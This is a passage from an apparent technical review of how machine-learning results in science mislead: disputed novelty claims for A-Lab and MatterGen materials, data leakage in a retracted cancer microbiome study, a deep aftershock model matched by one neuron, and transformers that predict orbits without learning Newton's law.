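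The evidence is less decisive for Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, in which tin and antimony were predicted to occupy separate sites, because the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide, and preferred this explanation because it needs no new material.

### What the correction changed

The 2026 *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had mistakenly included it. This reduced the count from 41 of 58 to 40 of 57. The researchers then reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged four inconclusive. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.

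The correction also says that "novel" was intended to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered product as a success if it has the target's composition and crystal structure. They report that in all 36 cases, they could fit the data satisfactorily only by including the target. This is compatible with much of the criticism, since the lab may have made its targets even if other chemists had made them decades earlier. The two groups still disagree about some products, which Leeman and colleagues consider mixtures of other known compounds. The correction probably has the better evidence on that question, because it uses the original data and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data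 from published graphs.

On novelty, the corrected supplement largely supports the critics. It lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 44 of the 57 targets. Of those 44, the researchers made or may have made 38, or 86%, counting the inconclusive cases and the two completed by hand. Of the other 13, they made or may have made only four, or 31%. A gap is not surprising, because chemists are more likely to have already made the easy compounds, but it suggests that the 63% rate overstates how often the lab would succeed with materials that nobody has made.

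One product, CaFe₂P₂O₉, may have been new when the robots made it. Its synthesis was the only one of the 36 in which Leeman and colleagues found none of the four problems. Mineralogists described a natural mineral with the same composition, but only after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted their paper.

The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). At that speed, manual refinement of every product would be a serious bottleneck.

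### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

MatterGen is a diffusion model for crystals that Microsoft trained on 608,000 computed materials. Users can specify a target property, such as bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. Given a target of 200 gigapascals (GPa), the model generated TaCr₂O₆, an ordered oxide of tantalum and chromium. Collaborators in Shenzhen made a sample and measured 169 GPa.

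Microsoft's *MatterGen* announcement calls the product a novel material whose structure matches the prediction, "with the caveat of compositional disorder between Ta and Cr". The developers knew that disorder could make a known material look new. They had written a program to test whether two ordered structures could be versions of the same disordered one, and they used it when counting the model's new materials.

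In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample belongs to a known family. Chemists first reported disordered TaCrO₄ in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. Its unit cell differs from that of Microsoft's sample by less than 0.1% in one direction and 0.6% in the other. The oxygen positions seem to differ only because the two groups described the same structure from different orientations. After a 90° rotation, the positions agree to within measurement error.

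The 1972 structure is also entry 956681 in the reference data that Microsoft used to check for novelty. According to Juelsholt's subtitle, the compound is in the training data, which contain at least three ordered structures that stand in for it. The matching program may have missed the connection because the compositions differ. TaCr₂O₆ has one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, while TaCrO₄ has equal numbers, so they cannot be rearrangements of the same atoms.

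### How motionless atoms shift a composition

Juelsholt repeated the Rietveld refinement on Microsoft's published data, starting from the 1972 structure and allowing for a chromium oxide impurity. This fit had a χ² of 1.508, compared with 3.596 for Microsoft's. The refined composition was Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, with an uncertainty of 0.02, which is closer to the known compound (0.50 tantalum) than to the predicted one (0.33).

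The two analyses differ mainly in how they treat atomic motion. Atoms vibrate, which blurs their positions and weakens the peaks, especially at large angles. The atomic displacement parameter B describes this motion, which multiplies the height of a peak by exp(−2B sin²θ/λ²). With B = 1 Å² and a wavelength of 1.54 Å, a peak at 2θ = 30° loses about 5% of its height and one at 90° loses about 34%. Microsoft's fit had displacement parameters of zero, which is physically impossible because it would mean that the atoms do not move at all.

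If a model treats the atoms as motionless, the refinement can partly reproduce the weakened peaks by replacing tantalum, which has 73 electrons, with chromium, which has 24. With 43% tantalum, a metal site has an average of 0.43 × 73 + 0.57 × 24 = 45 electrons, and with 33% it has 40. When Juelsholt fixed the displacement at a low but physically possible 0.1 Å², the tantalum share was still 41%, although the fit was much worse.

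The new composition is not certain either. Juelsholt obtained realistic displacements only after adding a correction for the X-ray instrument's slit, and Microsoft had not described the instrument. Such a correction also changes peak heights by an amount that depends on angle, so an error in it could affect the composition in much the same way. The correction may also account for part of the improvement in χ². Juelsholt acknowledges that the composition may be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again with a well-described instrument.

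Both analyses are plausible given the quantities of the ingredients, so the quantities can't show which is right. Juelsholt found 10% chromium oxide by weight, while Microsoft found 2%. With this impurity included, tantalum makes up 36% of all the metal atoms by Juelsholt's figures and 32% by Microsoft's. The share should be 33% if the chemists mixed the ingredients in the predicted ratio.

### Made, new and useful

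As Microsoft's own caveat about disorder implies, the Shenzhen team did not make the ordered crystal that MatterGen predicted. They may have made a disordered version with the predicted composition, but the evidence for that depends on the disputed refinement.

Whether TaCr₂O₆ is new depends on what counts as a new material. Nobody had reported its exact composition, but chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium oxides form a solid solution across this range. Juelsholt would count a new point in a solid solution as a discovery only if the series or that region of it was unexplored, or if the exact composition had unusually good properties. Without such a rule, anyone could claim an unlimited number of new materials by changing the proportions slightly. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites the reanalysis as evidence that disorder remains difficult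 for generative models, even with Microsoft's matching program.

Another group had measured a bulk modulus of 181 GPa for the known TaCrO₄, compared with 169 GPa for Microsoft's sample. Juelsholt argues that a model that predicted this property well should have generated the known compound first. This is a weaker objection, because Microsoft was looking for new materials and would have discarded a known one. But the comparison removes the main practical reason for treating the new composition as a discovery.

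Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen researchers before publication, and they do not appear to have published a reply. The reanalysis does not show how common such errors are. Among MatterGen's other publicly available predictions, Juelsholt found no previously reported compounds except some iron-based oxides, which Microsoft's researchers had already identified as probably disordered.

### Generative models against simple substitution

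Even if a model finds new materials, an older, simpler method might find more. In many fields, weak baselines can make neural networks look better than they are. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four generative models with two simple methods. One was ion exchange, which replaces an element in a known compound with another that often takes its place, for example turning CaTiO₃ into SrTiO₃. The other put random elements into known structure types and kept only combinations whose electric charges could balance.

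For each method, they collected 500 materials that were not in the Materials Project. They then calculated whether each was stable, meaning that it could not lower its energy by breaking down into other compounds.

| Method | Share of output not in database | Stable share of the 500 | New structure types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
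| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| Random elements | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0% |

Ion exchange repeated known materials more often than MatterGen did, but more of its output was both new and stable, at 6.7% (0.724 × 9.2%) compared with 2.8% for MatterGen. With a larger training set, MatterGen's stability rate rose from 3.0% to 5.4%. Its developers had reported that about 38% of its output was stable, unique and new, but they counted a material as stable if its energy was within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the limit, while Szymanski and Bartel allowed no margin. The looser rule includes some materials that chemists can make and many that they probably cannot.

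Unlike substitution, generative models can propose new types of structure, which is their main advantage. None of the new types in this test was stable, but the sample was small. MatterGen produced 36 of them, and if each had the model's usual 3% chance of being stable, there would be a one-in-three chance (0.97³⁶) of finding none.

Some apparently new structures are also close to known ones. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) sorts generated crystals into duplicates of training structures, substitutions, and crystals that are neither. One MatterGen crystal in the last group appeared to be a training structure with a nickel atom removed, and another appeared to be two training structures stacked together.

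Generative models did better when Szymanski and Bartel asked for a specific property. They looked for materials with a band gap, which determines what light a material absorbs, between 2.5 and 3.5 electronvolts. Of the new materials FTCP produced, 61% had such a band gap, compared with 37% for ion exchange. But only 3% of FTCP's materials in this test were stable, compared with 15% for ion exchange. When the target was a bulk modulus of at least 300 GPa, both methods had a success rate of only about 9%, while random substitution followed by a neural network that predicts the property reached 15%.

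All these comparisons use computed, ordered structures, so some of the "new" materials from any of the methods may be known disordered compounds. In *Dis-GEN*, Petersen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) address this by training a generative model on experimental structures from the ICSD, with a representation that allows shared and partly empty sites. Such a model can propose a disordered crystal directly, though chemists would still have to compare it with known solid solutions and synthesize it before calling it a discovery.

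## False signals created by data processing and leakage

Scientists usually filter, count and rescale measurements before giving them to a model, and a mistake at any of these steps can create a false pattern that the model learns. For example, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020) that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mix of microbes, and that a model could identify the cancer from the mix, usually with 95–100% accuracy. Other researchers then found that most of the reported microbes were not in the samples and that data processing had added artificial values that distinguished the cancer types. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

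The models were not neural networks. The 2023 review *Machine learning* describes the method as stochastic gradient boosting, which typically combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The false signal was in the data, as with the chemists' identities in drug research, so a neural network could have used it too. Researchers do train neural networks on such data. *An Explainable Graph Neural Framework to Identify Cancer‐Associated Intratumoral Microbial Communities* describes one trained on a different table of tumour microbes.

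### Human DNA counted as bacterial

Poore and colleagues used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection of genetic sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. Sequencing machines record genetic material as short fragments called reads. The researchers set aside the reads that matched the human genome and used a program called Kraken to search the rest for exact matches, at least 31 letters long, with 59,974 microbial genomes. This produced a table of read counts for 1,993 genera, or groups of related species, in 17,625 samples.

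In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) checked these counts against the original sequences for three cancer types. The first filter had missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the cancer. Kraken could not classify these reads as human because its database did not include the human genome. The database included many unfinished bacterial genomes, and thousands of such genomes contain pieces of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Kraken counted human reads that matched those pieces as bacterial.

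Poore and colleagues had reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample in 156 bladder samples, but the reanalysis found an average of 36. For *Mycobacterium*, the average fell from 411,000 to 6.

To confirm the cause, Gihawi and colleagues ran Kraken on about 12 million reads from one bladder tumour, changing only the database. With a database of *Streptococcus* genomes, Kraken classified 1.43 million read pairs as *Streptococcus*, but 98% of the matching reads also matched the human genome. When the researchers added the human genome to the database, the number of read pairs classified as *Streptococcus* fell to 10,792.

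In their reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), the original team found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, making up 0.0006% of its letters. They attributed the lower counts to a more complete human reference genome, which did not exist in 2020. Its absence may excuse the original error, but it does not make the original counts right, because reads that match a better human reference are almost certainly human.

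Even slight contamination of a bacterial genome with human DNA can have a large effect. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain that the misplaced DNA often consists of sequences that the human genome repeats many times. A single copy in one bacterial genome can therefore match tens or even hundreds of thousands of human reads.

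Sepich-Poore and colleagues also pointed out that they had reached the same conclusions in 2020 with a second program and database. When they tested that method on simulated human DNA, only about 0.003% of the reads matched a microbe. But the bladder samples averaged about 300 million reads each, so that rate would produce about 9,000 false matches per sample.

### How normalization labelled the tumours

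TCGA's samples came from many hospitals and several sequencing centres. Variations in equipment and procedure cause systematic differences in the data, called batch effects. Poore and colleagues tried to remove these effects by normalization, which adjusts measurements to make samples comparable. They used a tool called Voom to put the counts on a logarithmic scale, and a second tool to adjust them for technical factors such as the sequencing centre.

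Zero has no logarithm, so Voom's standard formula adds 0.5 to each count: log₂((r + 0.5)/(R + 1) × 10⁶), where r is the count for one genus and R is the sample's total. When r is zero, the result is about −1 for a total of one million reads and about −2 for two million. Samples with no reads from a genus can therefore receive different values for it, even before the second tool adjusts them.

The clearest example is *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect shrimp and other crustaceans. In the raw table, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. After normalization, 71 of the 79 tumours of adrenocortical carcinoma, an adrenal cancer, had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.

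A single threshold separates most of these tumours from the other samples. Labelling every sample at or below 3.078874655 as this adrenal cancer correctly identifies 71 of the 79 tumours (90%) and wrongly includes only 77 of the other 17,546 samples (0.4%). Gihawi and colleagues print the rule with a "greater than" sign, but their counts imply "at or below".

*Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) reports that the original team dismissed the difference in values as insignificant because it was only 0.006. But a decision tree checks only which side of a threshold a value falls on, so a tiny gap can separate samples as well as a large one. Neural networks are more sensitive to scale, but researchers usually rescale each input before training, which can enlarge small differences.

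The same thing happened with normal tissue. All 906 samples from patients with head and neck cancer had zero reads from *Mulikevirus*, yet after normalization the 70 normal tissue samples had lower values than the tumours, and the genus became the most important input for telling the two apart.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether normalized zeros alone could produce accurate models. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so no model could have learned anything from the raw counts. They replaced the zeros with the normalized values and ran the original code. The resulting models typically recognised 94% of the tumours of a given cancer type and rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the originals.

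Sepich-Poore and colleagues object that the normalization software was never given the cancer type. But the software could still have received that information indirectly, because each sequencing centre tended to handle particular cancers. Suppose one centre sequenced only adrenal tumours, another sequenced everything else, and every count for a virus is zero. If the software shifts one centre's values by 0.006 to correct for a general difference between the centres, the adrenal tumours will have a different value from all the others, which identifies them. Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the normalization went wrong.

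Austin and Korem (2025), who both also worked on the original team's reply, argue in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* that a link between disease and a nearly empty input does not prove leakage. Their counterexample uses the centred log ratio, which divides each value by the geometric mean of its sample and takes the logarithm. For example, adding 1 to every count to avoid zeros turns samples of (0, 9, 9) and (0, 99, 99) into (1, 10, 10) and (1, 100, 100). The geometric means are then 4.6 and 21.5, so the empty genus receives ln(1/4.6) = −1.5 in the first sample and ln(1/21.5) = −3.1 in the second. Austin and Korem point out that this calculation uses only one sample at a time, so it cannot leak information between samples.

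The objection is partly valid, because an empty input can legitimately carry information about the rest of its sample. But it provides no information about a shrimp virus, and most of the other counts in this case were wrong too. Voom and the second tool also adjust each sample using information from other samples, unlike the centred log ratio.

### Why implausible microbes exposed the error

Testing on held-out samples did not reveal the problem, because the normalized test samples carried the same artificial values as the training samples. The critics became suspicious when they saw which organisms the models relied on. The letter by Gihawi and colleagues lists some of the most important inputs:

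- **Bladder cancer:** bacteria from seaweed
- **Cancer of the eye:** bacteria that cause disease in coral
- **Cervical cancer:** viruses whose natural host is the grapevine
- **Prostate cancer:** microbes from hydrothermal vents on the sea floor

Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, told Retraction Watch that *Hepandensovirus* made no sense as a sign of adrenal cancer because it does not exist in humans. Such oddities led Gihawi and colleagues to look more closely at the raw data, but they did not treat the oddities as proof of an error.

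A plausibility check can also miss errors. The reported count of *Streptococcus* in bladder samples was about 16,000 times too high, but *Streptococcus* is common in people, so its presence in a tumour would not have looked strange.

The letter also reports that after the strictest removal of contaminants, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than always giving the more common answer. However, a model can fail this comparison and still have learned a strong signal, whether true or false. For example, the *Hepandensovirus* rule makes 85 errors (8 missed tumours and 77 false alarms), while a model that never diagnoses adrenal cancer makes only 79.

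### The defence and the retractions

Sepich-Poore and colleagues tried to rule out batch effects by training models separately on samples from each of seven sequencing centres. Models trained on raw counts were about as accurate as those trained on normalized counts, and both relied on similar genera. When they shuffled the cancer labels, accuracy fell sharply. They also found differences between cancer types after cleaning the data with newer methods, including the one their critics had used.

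The agreement between raw and normalized data suggests that normalization did not create the whole signal. But analysing each centre separately does not remove differences between the hospitals that supplied the tissue. In *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict cancer type from the source of the tissue alone. Within individual centres, the models' median score was 0.92 out of 1, where 0.5 is guesswork. A model trained on microbial data could therefore identify a hospital by its contamination and infer the cancer type from the hospital.

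Shuffling the labels does not rule out a batch effect, because it breaks the link between the label and every input. Accuracy falls whether the original link came from biology or from the batch effect. The test is more useful for finding errors that make a model look accurate even when the labels are random.

*Nature*'s editors retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024, after outside experts had reviewed the criticism and the reply. According to the notice, some findings were affected and the data no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. All the authors agreed to the retraction. By then, according to Retraction Watch, other papers had cited the study 610 times, and it had been important in founding the company Micronoma.

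More than a dozen studies had reused the data. In one, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin predicted patients' survival and response to drugs from tumour microbes. They retracted the paper in 2025 after reanalysing their data with updated methods and failing to reproduce the results (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

### Which tumours do contain microbes

Ge and colleagues extended the reanalysis to 5,734 TCGA samples from 25 cancer types. According to The Microbiologist's report on the version published in September 2025, half of the retracted study's counts were at least 56 times as high as the new ones, and 5% were about 9,000 times as high or more.

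They used only DNA sequences. Most of the retracted study's samples were RNA, which TCGA had collected by capturing molecules with a long tail that bacterial RNA lacks. Any bacterial sequence in those samples is therefore almost certainly contamination.

The new method still found microbes with a known link to cancer, which shows that it did not simply discard all microbial reads. Among 64 cervical tumours, 50 had more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. Of the 66 other samples from patients with this cancer, only one had that many reads from the main cancer-causing strain.

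Gihawi and colleagues' 2025 study used newer data, with much weaker batch effects, from 8,908 British patients with 22 types of cancer. Only colorectal tumours had microbes distinctive enough to identify the cancer reliably. When the model predicted colorectal cancer, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 45% for oral cancer and 39% for cancers of the upper digestive tract. The colorectal pattern also appeared in TCGA and in a third collection.

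The models for all cancer types had a median score of 0.85 on the same scale, which seems to support the original claim. But when a typical model predicted its cancer type, it was right only 18% of the time. A model can rank patients better than chance and still give mostly false alarms when the cancer is uncommon in the data.

Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, studied 16,369 tumour genomes from the same British project. They first tested their software on simulated mixtures of human and microbial DNA. The software removed every human read and kept about 80% of the microbial ones. A filter based on the older human reference genome left 5 million human reads in a sample with no microbes. The researchers also made real mixtures in the laboratory and processed blank samples. Skin bacteria appeared in the blanks,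 so they must have come from contamination.

To remove contaminants from the tumour data, Dohlman and colleagues excluded species that were about equally common in all cancer types. After this step, only colorectal, oropharyngeal (mouth and throat), oesophageal and stomach cancers consistently had microbes above the background level. Almost 95% of colorectal tumours contained more than one species. These results are good evidence for microbes in tumours of the mouth and digestive tract, where healthy tissue also has them, but weaker evidence against microbes elsewhere, because the filter would also remove a species that really lived in every kind of tumour.

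The original team's broader claim still has some support. In *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the updated tables from Sepich-Poore and colleagues and from Ge and colleagues. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, a cancer's microbes in one table resembled the same cancer's microbes in the other table more than they resembled the microbes of different cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the patterns are biological, not artefacts of processing.

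That conclusion is too strong, because both tables come largely from the same samples. If a hospital contaminated its tumour samples before sequencing, both methods could detect the contamination and agree. Neither table reliably identified patients known to have *Helicobacter pylori* or hepatitis B, although both did well at identifying those with human papillomavirus.

*Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the existence of a cancer microbiome as unresolved for tissues with very few microbes. Salzberg told MDedge that he could not prove there was no cancer microbiome, only that the reported ones were false positives.

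### Types of leakage and checks that catch them

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. It distinguishes eight types of leakage, which call for different checks.

| Type of leakage | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test data | Scoring a model on its training examples | Hold out examples before training |
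| Joint processing | Normalizing training and test samples together | Fit each processing step to the training data only |
| Joint selection of inputs | Using all samples to choose promising genes | Choose inputs from the training data only |
| Duplicates | The same scan in both sets | Remove duplicates before splitting |
| Illegitimate inputs | Using a treatment to diagnose the disease | Ask whether each input would be available in real use |
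| Information from the future | Training on later events than those in the test | Split by time |
| Related examples | Samples from one patient or hospital in both sets | Split by patient or hospital |
| Unrepresentative test data | Testing only on clear-cut cases | Test on the cases that matter in practice |

Using test data to select a model's inputs can make pure noise look predictive. Suppose a researcher has 20 patients, half of them healthy, and 1,000 random yes-or-no measurements of each. By chance, about 21 of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 15 of the 20 patients. If the researcher keeps those 21 and then sets aside ten patients for testing, the measurements will look about 75% accurate on the test patients. If the researcher selects measurements using only the other ten patients, their accuracy on the test patients will average 50%.

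When researchers repeat a test with different held-out groups, they must redo the selection and normalization each time, using only the training data. Related examples can be harder to recognise, as in a dispute over possible leakage in a network that predicts earthquake aftershocks.

Processing the folds separately might not have exposed the false signal in the cancer study. If software learns a correction for each sequencing centre from the training data, it will apply the same correction to test samples from that centre, and the correction can still reveal the cancer type. Testing on a centre left out of training is stricter, because the model cannot have learned that centre's batch effect. Splitting the data by time helps if a laboratory has changed its equipment or chemicals, but it will not expose a batch effect that stays the same.

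None of these splits would have revealed that human reads were being counted as bacteria, because every centre's samples contained human DNA and were classified using the same faulty database. In their letter, Gihawi and colleagues cite a separate list of machine learning pitfalls and point out that it assumes the measured features exist. Finding this kind of error requires going back to the raw data.

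One useful check for sequence data is whether the reads match many parts of a microbe's genome, as reads from a real microbe should. Ge and colleagues examined a lung sample in which an earlier study had reported 656,503 reads from the fungus *Trichosporon asahii*. When they compared all the sample's reads with the fungal genome, they found more than 54 million matches, but 99.99% were in the same stretch of 80 letters. Most of that stretch was an artificial sequence used in sequencing and mistakenly left in the published genome.

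Comparing each important input before and after processing would have exposed the *Hepandensovirus* error, because a column of zeros had become the best predictor of a cancer. A broader check is to run the whole analysis on an empty table. If the model still predicts well, researchers need to find out where the information came from.

Some confounding cannot be removed by reanalysis. If one hospital supplied all the samples of a cancer and no samples of other cancers, a model can identify the cancer by detecting which hospital a sample came from, and no split of the data will separate the two. Researchers would have to collect samples of that cancer from other hospitals and samples of other cancers from that hospital.

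## Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Removing leakage and confounders makes a model's accuracy more trustworthy, but it does not show why the predictions are right. A model can forecast a system well using a rule that would fail if someone changed the system. This matters most when scientists want to use the model to learn a cause or a physical law, not just to make forecasts.

### Why accuracy does not identify a cause

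Suppose several planets move in circular orbits around a single star, in units where the gravitational constant times the star's mass equals 1. A planet at distance r from the star accelerates towards it at a = 1/r². Its speed is v = 1/√r, so v⁴ also equals 1/r², and the rules a = 1/r² and a = v⁴ both fit every observation exactly. At r = 4, for example, the speed is 1/2 and both rules give 1/16.

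If a rocket doubles this planet's speed to 1 without moving it, the first rule still gives 1/16, but the second gives 1. Gravity depends on position, not speed, so the second answer is 16 times too large. More data on circular orbits, however precise, could not have revealed the difference. An intervention reveals it, and so does a wider range of observations that includes elongated orbits, where a planet's speed is rarely 1/√r.

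In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) recall two standard examples from philosophy. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause one. Given the sun's angle, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the length from the height, but only the flagpole's height explains the shadow's length.

### Aftershocks and a single neuron

A large earthquake sets off smaller ones nearby, and seismologists try to forecast where these will occur. The best-known physical criterion, Coulomb failure stress, estimates whether the main earthquake pushed the surrounding rock closer to slipping. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) used a deep network (one with many layers) to look for a better criterion.

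*Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) describes a neural network that estimated the probability of at least one aftershock in each of about 131,000 map cells covering the areas around 199 large earthquakes. For each cell, the network received the sizes of six components of the stress change and the negatives of those sizes. It had six layers of 50 neurons and 13,451 adjustable parameters.

The researchers scored the forecasts by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cell with an aftershock gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cell without one. Suppose two cells with aftershocks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.5 and 0.1. The cell with an aftershock scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.85, compared with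 0.58 for Coulomb stress.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched the deep network's AUC of 0.85 using logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with one neuron. Their model had one input, the sum of the absolute stress components, and two adjustable parameters. At the standard threshold, both models had a precision of 5.4%, so about 19 in 20 of the cells they flagged had no aftershock.

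The AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cells. A logistic regression with one input ranks them in the same order as that input, so the stress measure alone gives the same AUC of 0.85 without machine learning. Mignan and Broccardo point out that several members of the original team had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for such measures in 2017.

A second model used no stress values at all. It computed the probability of an aftershock as

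1/(1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)),

where r is the distance from the rupture and d is the average slip of the fault, both in metres. With a slip of 1 metre, this gives 0.71 at 10 kilometres and 0.19 at 100 kilometres. (The training data had equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, so these values are far higher than the real frequencies.) The model's AUC was 0.86. *Nature*, which had published the original study, also published the criticism, as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019).

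The low score for Coulomb stress may be misleading. Mignan suggests it would score about 0.85 if the calculation assumed that the main earthquake relieved all the stress in the region, but calls this speculation.

Shah (2019), a data scientist, complained in *Stand Up for Best Practices* that leakage had made the network's accuracy unrealistic. The main evidence was that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data, whereas models usually do slightly worse on new data. This is suspicious but doesn't prove leakage, because the test earthquakes may have been easier. Leakage from the training data also cannot explain why a single stress measure reaches an AUC of 0.85 on the same test, since training does not change how that measure ranks the cells. Shah's other complaint, that nobody should build a six-layer network when a simpler model is as accurate, has much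 better support.

*Nature* declined to correct the paper. According to Shah, the journal said the researchers were mainly interested in insight into the natural world, not in the design of the algorithm. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) reports that DeVries and Meade, another member of the team, said Shah's concerns had no scientific foundation and that they had achieved the insight they wanted. In a separate reply to Mignan and Broccardo, Meade called the close match with a simpler model "a core result of our paper".

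Meade has a point, because the original paper did report that a few simple stress measures explained most of the network's performance. But the simple models are the strongest evidence against the claim of insight. The stress values are calculated from the slip and shape of the rupture, so they carry information about slip and distance. If slip and distance alone forecast aftershocks equally well, the network's accuracy is not evidence that it learned how stress triggers them.

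### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses in the 17th century, and Newton later explained them with his law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. The transformer received the positions of the star and planets, each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and predicted the next positions.

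The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that a model explains. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little from one observation to the next. Guessing that every planet stays where it is already explains about 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average position. But the transformer did predict orbits well. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's error one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

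Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet. They used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor, and the forces often pointed in the wrong direction.

For a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two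 most similar known examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples.

That comparison is not quite fair. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network could not have inferred it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying two true forces from each test system. The objection does not apply to the test on our solar system, where they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. Rescaling cancels the masses, so the rescaled force depends only on the planet's position relative to the Sun, which the network received.

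An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why such failures occur. Vafa and colleagues took networks that predicted legal moves almost perfectly and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. Training to predict legal moves had preserved about as much information about the board as that task needed. A network may likewise need to learn much less than a law of gravity to predict orbits.

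### Which design choices recover the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies three design choices that determine whether a transformer learns the force. The first is whether to round the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues rounded them to 7,000 possible values, and their network represented each value by its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the best linear map from the lists to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map, a network cannot calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used unrounded coordinates instead.

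With unrounded coordinates, small errors build up as the network predicts from its own predictions. In one example, the planet crashed into its star or flew off. The second choice was therefore to add random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

The third choice was how many past positions the network receives. Over a short time step Δt, a planet moves according to

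next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last is the bend caused by gravity. At distance 1 from the star, with the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, the bend is 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. A network that receives only two positions must work out this bend from the force to predict the next position, but one that receives 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

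The researchers used linear probing, which looks for weighted sums of the network's internal values that match known quantities. When the network received two past positions as input, they could recover the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

These results are weaker than a rediscovery of Newton's law. The network did not output a formula, and a probe finds only quantities that someone already thought to look for. All the simulated stars also had the same mass, so the force depended only on position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses varied, and a network cannot infer a star's mass from two positions. It would need at least three positions to calculate the acceleration, so the two-position design would have to change to solve the original problem.

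In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the rounded coordinates and added physical information in other ways. In one version, the network also learned to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across three training runs, its average squared error in predicting positions fell from 1.08 to 0.14, though the error without this addition varied greatly between runs.

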